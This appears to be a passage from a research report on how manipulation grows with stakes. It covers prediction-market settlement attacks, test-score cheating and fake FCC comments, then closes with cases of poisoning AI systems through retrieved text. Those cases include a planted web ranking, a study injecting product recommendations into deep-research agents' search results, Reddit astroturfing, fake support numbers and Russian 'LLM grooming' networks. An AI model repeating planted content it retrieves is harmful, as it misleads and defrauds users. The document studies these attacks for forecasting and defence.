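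Zhang (2019) studies the general problem, which can arise wherever a contract pays out according to the price of something that people trade separately, such as oil, gold or cattle. A simple calculation shows why the size of the bet matters so much. Suppose that each unit a trader buys raises the price by k, so k is large in a thinly traded market. To raise the price by an amount d, the trader has to buy d/k units at an average of d/2 above the original price, and loses that premium when the price falls back. If the trader also holds contracts on B units, the profit is

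Bd − d²/(2k)

The best choice of d is kB, which gives a profit of kB²/2. Doubling the bet therefore quadruples the profit.

For example, if buying 1,000 units raises the price by $1, a trader with contracts on 5,000 units profits most by pushing the price up by $5. The trader gains $25,000 on the contracts and loses $12,500 on the purchases. Doubling the contracts to 10,000 units raises the best profit from $12,500 to $50,000. In the earlier model of the number of attackers, payoffs grow in proportion to a channel's influence, so that model could badly underestimate the pressure on a thinly traded price when the bets that depend on it grow.

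This calculation ignores punishment and the cost of building up the bet. It also assumes that nobody trades against the manipulator, which defenders of prediction markets dispute.

### The case that markets correct themselves

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at about 60 per cent. Someone who wants a candidate to look popular might buy enough contracts to push the price to 70 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance is 60 per cent can then sell at 70 cents and expect to make ten cents on each contract at the manipulator's expense. Those sales push the price back down.

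The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modelled manipulation in prediction markets in 2009. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, summarise the result: a manipulator's orders raise the returns to informed trading and can make prices more accurate. This is because more people take the trouble to become informed when they can win money from a manipulator. Hanson and Oprea also ran a laboratory experiment with David Porter in 2006, in which some participants had an incentive to push the price in one direction. The others expected biased orders and allowed for them, and prices stayed as accurate as before.

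Evidence from real elections is similar. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to make their chances look better. They found that the effects on prices soon faded. They also placed 15 bets of their own in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that the historical evidence doesn't show what prices would have been without the manipulation attempts. Fifteen bets in two markets are also too few to detect a small, lasting effect.

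### How long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test between December 2023 and May 2024 on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bet the price up by five percentage points in the first group, bet it down by five in the second, and did nothing in the third. If other traders fully corrected the prices, the ten-point gap between the first two groups should have closed.

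| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the shift that traders had undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders did push prices back, but slowly, and more than half of the effect was still there after two months. The model behind the experiment offers a reason. Traders may treat the price itself as information, so that after a false bet

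new belief = h × market price + (1 − h) × own opinion

where h is the weight they give to the market. If h is 1, everybody adopts the false price and nobody corrects it. Even if h is 0, cautious traders with limited money may not bet enough to bring the price all the way back.

Prices recovered faster where traders had other sources of information. Over the first week, traders undid 47 per cent of the shift in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, but only 23 per cent in the others. That difference could be due to chance, because only about 9 per cent of the markets were on both sites. Traders also undid more of the shift in markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours (51 per cent) than in quieter ones (19 per cent).

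Prices may have recovered slowly largely because so little money was at stake. To save money, Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than about $2. In a market that started at 50 per cent, a trader who noticed the error and fully corrected it could expect to gain about ten cents for charity, and few people will research a question for so little.

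A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency people could exchange for dollars. The average bet was $15.72, and by the same calculation, anyone who corrected it could earn about 60 cents. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the effect was still visible after six days.

These experiments show that small false movements can survive for a long time in quiet markets, but not that they would in a presidential election market where people have bet hundreds of millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a shift of a given size might last even longer there, because undoing it would take far more money and a large bet suggests that the bettor knows something. But a large market also attracts professionals who look for such errors, and the busier markets in their sample recovered faster.

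### What counter-trading needs

Counter-trading works when somebody knows the price is wrong, can earn enough by correcting it to justify the effort, and has enough money to outweigh the manipulator. It also has to happen before anyone acts on the price. A correction that takes a month doesn't help if the manipulator wanted to influence the next day's headline.

Star ratings fail mainly because nobody earns anything for being right. A diner who knows that a 4.8-star restaurant is mediocre can leave a poor review, but gets no reward for it and has only one vote, however certain or rich. A rival restaurant gains from lowering the rating, and keeps gaining after the rating falls below what the restaurant deserves, so rivals' attacks don't tend to stop once the rating is accurate. A trader, by contrast, starts to lose money after pushing a price below its true value.

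Training data is even further from meeting these conditions. Nobody pays out on whether a web page was true, so correcting one earns no profit, and people who could correct it usually can't see how much it influenced a model. Users who rate a chatbot's answers don't earn anything for accuracy either. Volunteers correct some errors anyway, as on Wikipedia, but the number of corrections doesn't automatically rise with the size of the error. The record of election markets is therefore no reason to expect ratings or training data to correct themselves.

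Libor failed in a simpler way. Outsiders who thought a bank's answer was false couldn't submit a better one.

### Changing what settles the bet

Counter-traders also need the bet to settle on something the manipulator can't change. If the manipulator can change it, people who bet on the truth lose. In the suspected tampering with the Paris thermometer, someone who bet on the real temperature would have lost to the trader who bet on the false one.

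The best measurements of such attacks come from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which opened to the public on February 12, 2026. It paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window, so a trader could buy the contract and then buy Bitcoin just before the window closed to push the price up. The settlement price combined data from many exchanges but usually followed the price on Binance, the largest, very closely.

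Only the Bitcoin price at the close settled the bets, so manipulating it could be worthwhile even though the bets were small relative to total Bitcoin trading. In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. If trading on Binance was evenly spread, about $105,000 of Bitcoin changed hands in the last ten seconds, roughly the value of the contracts. A forecaster comparing a bet with the market that settles it should therefore look only at trading while the settlement price is forming.

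Dai and colleagues found that net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 per cent after the contract's launch. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was nearly even and a small price change could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, as it would if someone had bought Bitcoin only to affect the bet.

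They then singled out about 1,600 windows with unusually large late orders. When these orders went against a side that the market had given at least a 90 per cent chance, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in ordinary windows. Such bets appeal to a manipulator because a contract on the unlikely side costs a few cents and pays a dollar. They also count against the idea that traders were only hedging contracts they had sold, since a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge.

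News in the last ten seconds would also cause large orders and overturn favourites, so the 34 per cent is not a clean measure of manipulation. Comparing contracts with different rules gives more convincing evidence. At the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, where a late push is less likely to decide the result, order flow rose by only about 7 per cent. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the five-minute contract on an average price, soon taken over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had a sixth of its former effect. The unusual orders largely disappeared, and traders did not seem to adapt by spreading their purchases over the whole minute.

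Dai and colleagues also estimated the number of attackers, which is rare in this field, and identified 821 accounts as probable manipulators, about one in 300 of those that traded the contract. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months, an average of about $10,000 each, and broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows.

Because the method selects accounts that made money in these windows, it probably includes some lucky traders and misses manipulators who lost. This selection also makes the rule change's effect on profits look larger than it was. A group of 921 accounts chosen the same way made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and only $8,000 in the 79 days after. Lucky traders among them would have done worse in the second period anyway, but luck can't explain why the late orders on Binance also disappeared.

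### Disputed votes on Polymarket

Many Polymarket bets can't be settled with a price feed because they concern events such as elections and wars. The site settles these with UMA's oracle, whose designers want corrupting it to cost more than it yields. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. If a dispute continues, UMA's token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, and those who voted incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

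*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1 per cent of those that had settled through UMA. This is not a count of attacks, because many disputes are honest disagreements about wording. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 world blitz chess championship, where the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but the market could pay out on only one of them. An attack can also succeed without a dispute if nobody notices the false proposal in time.

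The stakes of a dispute can be very large. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that a market on a peace deal with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that large token holders have concentrated voting power that can influence how such disputes are decided. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation. That remains an allegation, and concentrated votes don't prove that anyone voted dishonestly.

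Ambiguous wording probably makes corruption cheaper than the designers assumed. An attacker has to outvote everyone who knows the facts when they are clear, but when they are unclear, voters who want to avoid losing tokens have to guess what the majority will say, and may follow a large holder whose opinion they know. That holder could then decide the result without owning a majority of the tokens.

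The payoff can also grow after a dispute begins. In 2,347 of the disputed markets, people were still trading within 24 hours of the first objection, and a vote takes two to four days. A token holder therefore has time to bet on an outcome and then vote for it. To judge the risk, an investigator would need to match voters' accounts with bettors' accounts, which is difficult when one person can use several.

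News reports can settle bets too, which gives a losing bettor a reason to press a journalist to change a story. The journalist gains nothing from either version, so may not know the bet exists. Sending a message takes almost no effort, and many bettors can do it at once. A forecaster assessing such a market should find out how many independent reports it requires to settle a bet, because one reporter is much easier to press than several.

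### Why insider trading needs a separate count

An official who knows about a secret decision and bets on it may be breaking the law, and takes money from other traders, but the bet moves the price towards the truth. Nothing false enters the channel, so this isn't poisoning. An official who delays an announcement to win a bet corrupts the decision, but this isn't poisoning either, because the market still settles on what really happened.

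Insider trading and manipulation can look identical from the outside, because in both cases an anonymous account makes a well-timed bet on an unlikely outcome and wins. The winning bet in Paris, taken alone, could have come from a lucky trader or a good meteorologist. A total such as the one in Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) can help to estimate poisoning pressure only after someone has separated the bettors who knew the truth from those who tried to falsify the record.

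## What changes when an existing measure gains or loses importance

The effect of stakes is easier to see by following one measure as its importance changes than by comparing Libor, star ratings and Wikipedia, which differ in too many other ways. If Campbell's law is right, manipulation should increase when officials start to rely on a measure and decrease when they stop.

Cases that isolate the effect of stakes are rare, because the difficulty and risk of cheating often change at the same time. Many of the known cheats are also teachers and local officials, who could lose their jobs and whose number is limited. On a channel open to everyone, higher stakes can also attract newcomers.

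### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people. Without manipulation, there should be nearly as many people just above 47 as just below it. From 1998 there were far fewer just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. National household surveys, in which people could not gain benefits by their answers, showed no such gap.

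Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people received altered scores, at a cost of around 7 per cent of the country's health and social security budget. Officials appear to have done much of the altering. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.

Sometime after July 1997, the central government sent local officials the formula, which showed them which answers would produce a qualifying score. Within about 18 months, the gap was visible in the national data. Higher stakes can't explain why it first appeared in 1998, because the insurance already depended on the score. But some of its later growth may reflect higher stakes, since after 2002 the score also determined who got help with housing, food and education.

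Before they had the formula, some local politicians scheduled large numbers of interviews just before elections, when many voters thought an interview was enough to qualify. This was opportunistic, but it didn't require anyone to record a false answer. The politicians already wanted votes, and with the formula they could win them more effectively.

Elections provide better evidence about payoff. An extra vote is worth more to a mayor's party in a close race. Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself across several elections and found a larger gap in the six months before an election if the previous election had been close. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the gap. They found no such link in the six months before that, or in the same months a year earlier. The effect is modest, but differences in access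 to the formula are unlikely to explain this timing.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In Chicago the stakes of a school test rose while the test stayed much the same. Before 1996, teachers and parents used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to see how a child was progressing. Then the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that didn't improve could lose its entire staff. The district also started holding back pupils in three grades if their scores were too low.

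Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched test results from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had changed pupils' answers. They flagged classrooms where scores jumped one year and stalled the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely series of answers. Under their strictest definition, the rate of cheating was 1.1 per cent. The two policies raised this rate by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points in classrooms one standard deviation below average, so together they would have roughly doubled it.

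Classrooms with high scores had little to fear from either policy and showed no significant change. The average increase across all classrooms was small enough to be due to chance, so someone looking only at the district's overall rate could have concluded that stakes didn't matter. The increase in weak classrooms is more striking because the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years.

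The method also passed a direct check in 2002, when the district retested some classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the original test. The classrooms that Jacob and Levitt had considered most suspicious lost 16 points in reading, more than half of their apparent gain for the year, while randomly chosen classrooms lost about two. But Jacob and Levitt's estimates of the policies' effects are averages over several years, so they don't show whether teachers responded immediately or gradually.

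### Who gained from New York's exam scores

New York's high-school students have to pass state tests called the Regents exams to graduate. The main pass mark was 65, but a score of 55 was once enough for a lesser diploma. Until 2012, teachers marked the papers of students at their own school. Andrews (2016) reports that students were 14 times as likely to score 65 in history as 64. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated the smooth distribution of scores that honest marking would have produced. By this estimate, between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short of a pass mark.

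Higher stakes for schools and teachers did not increase the share of near misses that teachers raised. It was 60 per cent in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city authorities began to judge schools by the exams, and 42 per cent between 2008 and 2010. A randomised experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that partly depended on exam results. Teachers raised 41 per cent of near misses in those schools and 44 per cent in the others.

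Dee and colleagues think that teachers mainly wanted to help their students, and changes in the pass marks support this. As the state phased out the lesser diploma, manipulation declined around 55 and increased around 65, a shift that was clear from 2008. Teachers therefore responded to what was at stake for their students. A forecast based on what teachers could earn would have missed this, even though Becker's "psychic" income allows for it.

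Teachers in Chicago may have reacted differently to pressure on schools than teachers in New York because changing an answer sheet is plainly fraud, while a New York teacher could add a mark to an essay and call it judgement. New York State also required a second marking of maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. Where cheating is this easy, most people willing to do it may already be doing it, so an additional incentive would have little effect.

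Reducing the opportunity to cheat lowered manipulation much faster. Newspapers published the evidence in February 2011, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. Teachers had raised between 62 and 73 per cent of near misses to a pass at 65 in June 2010, compared with between 13 and 17 per cent in June 2011. The next year, about half of the city's high schools sent papers to central marking sites. Manipulation fell to almost nothing in those schools and stayed at about 12 per cent in the rest. It disappeared everywhere in 2013, when all schools used central marking. The exams still decided who graduated, so these falls are evidence about the effect of opportunity rather than stakes.

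### The net neutrality comments

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments in 2014 and 2017 on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike. It received nearly four million comments in 2014 and 21.7 million in 2017, according to the Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that New York's Attorney General later found that about 18 million of the 2017 comments were fake.

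There is no similar count for 2014, although the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* found reused email addresses and fictional postal addresses in that year's comments too. Even if every comment in 2014 had been fake, the number of fakes would have more than quadrupled by 2017. Fakes also became harder to spot, because the form letters of 2014 were exact copies, while some in 2017 rearranged stock phrases so that each looked original.

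It is less clear how much the stakes had risen. The regulator was considering much the same question as before, so internet providers probably didn't have four times as much to gain. The comments may instead have become more valuable as a show of public support. American agencies aren't allowed to count comments as votes, but Fortune (2021) reports that a broadband industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing the existing rules.

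The industry group Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The group had hired six marketing firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all the firms responsible for recruiting invented the responses instead (Insurance Journal, 2023). The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

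The firms' payoff was therefore a marketing fee, which they would presumably have earned whatever the FCC decided. A forecaster who listed only people with an interest in net neutrality would have missed them. Such a list should also include contractors paid by volume, especially if their clients have little reason to check the work.

Another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from one college student, so that student and six firms with their subcontractors account for about 90 per cent of the fakes.

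The comments also arrived unevenly. Pew counted 453 on the opening day, an average of 5,832 a day between May 30 and July 8, and 1.4 million on July 12, when activists organised an online protest. On July 19, more than 475,000 arrived in a single second. A forecast based on June alone would have been far too low for July. These figures include genuine comments, but they show how quickly pressure could change on a channel where only 3 per cent of submissions definitely had a verified email address.

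Later consultations on net neutrality drew far fewer comments. One in 2020 received just over 3,000 in 30 days, according to Next TV's *Net Neutrality Docket is Now FCC's Busiest*, and another had almost 20,000 by early November 2023, according to Eggerton's *FCC's Net Neutrality Docket Heats Up*. Investigations may have deterred forgers, but the lower numbers could also reflect the narrower question in 2020 and the fact that the 2023 consultation was still open when the comments were counted. Nobody seems to have counted the fake comments in either consultation.

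Penalties can't have had much effect at first. New York announced settlements worth more than $4.4 million with three firms in 2021, and three others agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023. By then, marketing firms from the net neutrality campaign had also helped produce more than a million fake comments for other government consultations. One of them, LCX, supplied made-up responses for about 900,000 comments to environmental and energy agencies in 2017 and 2018. A consultation can therefore attract fake comments partly because firms already have a business producing them for other consultations.

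### Links that stopped counting

Search engines rank web pages partly by the links that point to them, so spammers filled blog comments with links to their own sites. In January 2005, Google announced that it would ignore links carrying a hidden label called nofollow, so that "spammers get no benefit" from abusing public comments (Google, 2005). Yahoo and MSN also supported the label. This came unusually close to removing the benefit of an attack without changing the effort or risk involved.

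There seem to be no good measurements of what happened next, but people who ran websites were mostly disappointed. In *Should make nofollow implementation cleaner and easier to remove* (2007), markjaquith told other developers of the blogging software WordPress that the label "didn't appreciably stop comment spam". Another developer replied that this had never been its purpose. A reader commented on ma.tt's *Wikipedia nofollows* (2007) that the volume of spam "has not been affected at all" after two years. These accounts are weak evidence, because people with a spam problem are more likely to write about it, and spam might have grown even faster without the label.

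The label also left spammers some benefit, because readers could still click on the links. The Signpost's *Nofollow tag* (2005) pointed out that some sites that copied Wikipedia's articles probably wouldn't use the label, so a spammer could still benefit from those copies. Wikipedia applied the label to all external links in January 2007. According to iTnews' *Wikipedia shuts out link spammers*, the change was prompted by a search-ranking contest in which one entrant had created a spam entry on the site.

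Some people had predicted that the label wouldn't deter spammers. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow*, reported the programmer Mark Pilgrim's view that they would keep posting in the hope of hitting an undefended site. Suppose it costs $100 to post a link on a million blogs, and each link that still counts is worth one cent. If nine blogs in ten use the label, the other 100,000 links are worth $1,000, so the spammer keeps posting on all of them. Avoiding the protected blogs would save at most $90, and checking each page for the label might cost nearly as much as posting.

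In this example, a protected blog gets as much spam as before until fewer than one blog in a hundred is unprotected. Similarly, attackers may keep attacking a channel that has become worthless to them if they can use the same tool on it as on many others.

Some spam didn't depend on links. Nadel's *I am strongly against the rel nofollow link attribute* describes a comment form that kept receiving spam even though it plainly stated that it wouldn't turn addresses into links.

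### Why manipulation can outlast its payoff

Manipulation sometimes decreases as readily as it increases. New York's teachers largely stopped adjusting scores around 55 once that mark no longer mattered, and suspicious late Bitcoin orders largely disappeared after Polymarket made them less effective. Teachers decide what to do with each paper, and traders soon notice a loss. Link spam suggests that manipulation increases more readily than it decreases, but spam software keeps posting until somebody changes or stops it.

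Spammers who have already paid for their tools may also continue when the expected income is too low to attract new spammers. Suppose the software and list of targets cost $5,000 to put together and $500 a year to run. Someone who expects to use them for a year will start only if the expected income is more than $5,500. Once the tools exist, continuing is worthwhile as long as they bring in more than $500 a year, so the income would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before the spammer had a reason to stop.

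Attackers may also keep targeting a channel after its defences improve. A reader quoted in *Why comment spam still exists* (2011) had run a blog without the nofollow label for a while and found that it attracted more spam. The reader thought the effects were still noticeable later.

Habits can have a similar effect where people cheat by hand. In Chicago, a classroom with signs of cheating one year was 9.6 percentage points more likely to show them in the same subject the next. Dee and colleagues found that a New York school's rate of manipulation in a subject between 2004 and 2006 strongly predicted its rate over the following three years if the same teachers stayed, but predicted almost nothing if all of them had left. The practice seems to have depended more on particular groups of teachers than on schools.

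This evidence is not enough to reliably estimate how quickly poisoning attempts decline after a channel loses importance. They should decline fastest where each attempt takes some work and attackers can see whether it succeeded. Given the complaints about nofollow, automated attacks spread across many channels may not decline noticeably even within two years.

### How much manipulation grows with stakes

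The table compares manipulation at lower and higher stakes in the cases with usable figures. The Chicago row for all classrooms adds together the average effects of the two policies.

| Change | Lower stakes | Higher stakes | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago: both policies, weak classrooms | 1.1% | about 2.2% | 2.0 |
| Chicago: both policies, all classrooms | 1.1% | about 1.4% | 1.3, possibly chance |
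| New York: exams used to judge schools | 60% of near misses | 42% of near misses | 0.7 |
| New York: bonuses for staff | 44% of near misses | 41% of near misses | 0.9 |
| FCC: 2014 and 2017 consultations | at most 4 million fakes | 18 million fakes | at least 4.5 |

As a rough starting point, a forecaster could expect a major increase in stakes to multiply manipulation by one to five, with two as the central guess. The low end comes from New York, where higher stakes for schools and teachers brought no increase in manipulation. The central guess comes from the weak classrooms in Chicago, where the new policies gave people a clear reason to cheat. The high end comes from the FCC's comments, and the true multiple there could be higher because the number of fakes in 2014 was probably well below four million.

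The evidence for this range is very weak. Nobody measured how much the stakes grew in any of these cases, so the range can't show what happens when stakes exactly double or provide the tail exponent for the earlier formula. Four of the five rows concern teachers, and a handful of firms and one student dominate the fifth. Researchers also tend to study measures that people already suspect are being manipulated, which probably makes the range too high for an ordinary channel.

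A multiplier doesn't help when the starting level is close to zero. In Colombia, the gap at 47 went from undetectable to obvious after officials received the formula, and nobody could have predicted that by multiplying the earlier level. Forecasters should therefore adjust separately for anything that makes an attack easier, such as a published formula or new software, even if the stakes haven't changed.

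## Who has tried to steer AI systems through the text they read

The record of attempts to influence AI systems consists of separate cases, nearly all made public since 2024 by journalists, security researchers or leaks of documents. Nobody logs these attempts the way Wikipedia logs its edits. The people behind them want very different things, from selling supplements to swinging an election, but most work through retrieval rather than pretraining data.

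### Why attackers start with retrieval

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page on his own website with a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

Germain's test was easy because nobody else had written about the subject, so no other page contradicted his. But he knew the result the next day, whereas text aimed at pretraining data would have taken months to show any effect.

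*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested harder cases, where the planted text had to compete with genuine pages. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches on a question and then write a report with citations. The study put 176 questions to three open-source agents, on subjects such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a broadband contract. An attacker can't predict which searches an agent will run, but the same few Reddit threads and YouTube videos kept coming up, so this hardly mattered. One agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

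For each subject, Zhang and colleagues took the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service. They made the change in their own software, between the search engine and the agent, so nothing false went onto the web.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report then named the invention | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
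| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

These success rates are high for a single sentence, but all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the test assumed that no moderator would delete the sentence. Success also varied widely by subject. When the altered page came up, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30 per cent. For weight-loss supplements, the altered pages never reached the agents, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those searches.

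Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without publishing false text, so they counted the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI's equivalent, which cited three such pages in 176 reports. Someone who posts on Reddit may therefore have a fair chance of influencing Google's agent and almost none of influencing OpenAI's, although an agent can also use pages that it doesn't cite.

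Suppose 1,000 people a month ask agents for the best antivirus program, 30 per cent of the agents' reports name the product planted by such a comment, one in 100 of those readers buys it, and each sale makes $20. The comment then earns $60 a month for as long as it stays up. If it cost $5, like the hotel reviews once sold on Fiverr, it would pay for itself in less than three days, but it would earn nothing if a moderator deleted it before the search engine indexed it.

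Retrieval also suits people who already know how to manipulate search engines. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional search optimisation is an industry of more than $80 billion a year. A page that ranks high in Google's results is likely to reach an AI system that uses those results, so search optimisation firms can attack such systems with their existing tools.

### Sellers who pose as customers

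The new version of the trade is called generative engine optimisation. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but it becomes poisoning when the seller pretends to be somebody else. A hotel that rewrites its own website so that chatbots get its check-in times right isn't poisoning anything. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes campaigns that do something similar with their policies, which most people would count as electioneering.

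Companies are trying to steer AI search through Reddit posts, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The company RedRover advertises that it will place brands in Reddit discussions to change what AI search recommends. Moderators of r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment on their own health, banned all discussion of peptides because they could no longer keep up with fake posts from peptide sellers. In one thread, an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After others replied, the user added a link to the app "since people keep asking". A moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

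After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, other forums reported similar attacks, which prompted the researchers to test 460 questions about supplements, adapted from real Reddit posts. Altering one search result per question got an invented compound into 10 per cent of the reports. The rate was lower than in the main experiment mostly because the questions were more varied, so the chosen pages came up only about a fifth of the time.

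No one has published a count of promotional posts aimed at AI systems or an estimate of the money spent on them. The evidence that they are profitable comes largely from anecdotes and from case studies by marketers who sell the service. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the site has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and that such campaigns can backfire when users notice them. Clumsy posts may backfire, but Reddit users' reactions matter less to a seller who is writing for a chatbot.

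The ban on discussing peptides removed honest posts along with the fake ones, leaving AI systems with fewer good posts on the subject. No measure of successful attacks includes this harm.

### Fraudsters with telephone numbers

People who want to cancel a flight or unblock a bank card often ask a chatbot for the number to call. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published *Dark Sourcery*, a report on the criminals who supply false numbers. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, with thousands of new posts appearing every day on social media and on government and university websites. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help and charges far more than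 the official fee.

This fraud predates chatbots. Gizmodo, in an article on an earlier report by the security company Aurascape, notes that con artists have planted fake support numbers in Google's search results for years. Aurascape found such numbers in answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and in Google's AI Overviews. Fake shops have also spread from search results to chatbots. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found them in ChatGPT's results.

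Fraudsters fit the payoff model best of all the attackers in this record. A false support number largely solves Herley's two problems of finding victims and getting paid, because victims make the call themselves and expect to pay. Tech Edition (2025) mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for a food-delivery company's helpline. If a post costs one cent, 2,000 posts a day cost $20, and one such loss would cover five months of posts. Call-centre staff would cost much more, so the posts are probably a small part of the budget.

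The scale is easier to establish than the effect. It is not known how many victims got a false number from an AI system or how much the fraudsters earn. A few groups with good software could produce thousands of posts a day, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people have been able to take part.

Penalties look weak. Google told the researchers that its rewards for reporting security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Many of the impersonated companies replied that nobody had broken into their own systems. Deleting the posts doesn't reliably help either, since archived copies can still supply the numbers.

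### States and their contractors

The largest operation by volume is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates its launch to April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

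Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably targeting AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, lent support to this interpretation when he told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

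Dougan's remark is good evidence that Russian propagandists had thought of steering AI systems by then, but not that this aim explains the network. The sites opened seven months before ChatGPT was released. A quota of articles would also explain why the people running the sites published so much that nobody read.

Documents leaked from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, give clearer evidence of an intent to influence AI systems. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. In a plan for Germany, the agency says it had created 200,000 web pages and sets targets of editing 100 articles a month and using them to "train" six AI platforms a month. The journalists confirmed that 42 websites shown in the files existed, but the 200,000 pages are the agency's own figure.

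Another proposal, dated April 14, called for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, with invented crimes added to a politician's page. The June 7 election was less than eight weeks away, too soon for the site to enter pretraining data, so it could influence the vote only through AI systems that retrieved its pages or people who read them. Three similar Armenian sites already existed, but their hosting company had suspended them by June 9. The prime minister, whom Russian operators had been attacking, won decisively.

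The agency's files contain many performance targets, but no budget for the AI work and no test of whether any chatbot changed its answers. Like the marketing firms that invented comments on net neutrality, such a contractor gets paid for activity its client can count, and pages are easier to count than changed minds. A forecaster should use such groups' budgets and targets to estimate how much they will try to influence AI systems, because the groups may carry on for years without having any effect.

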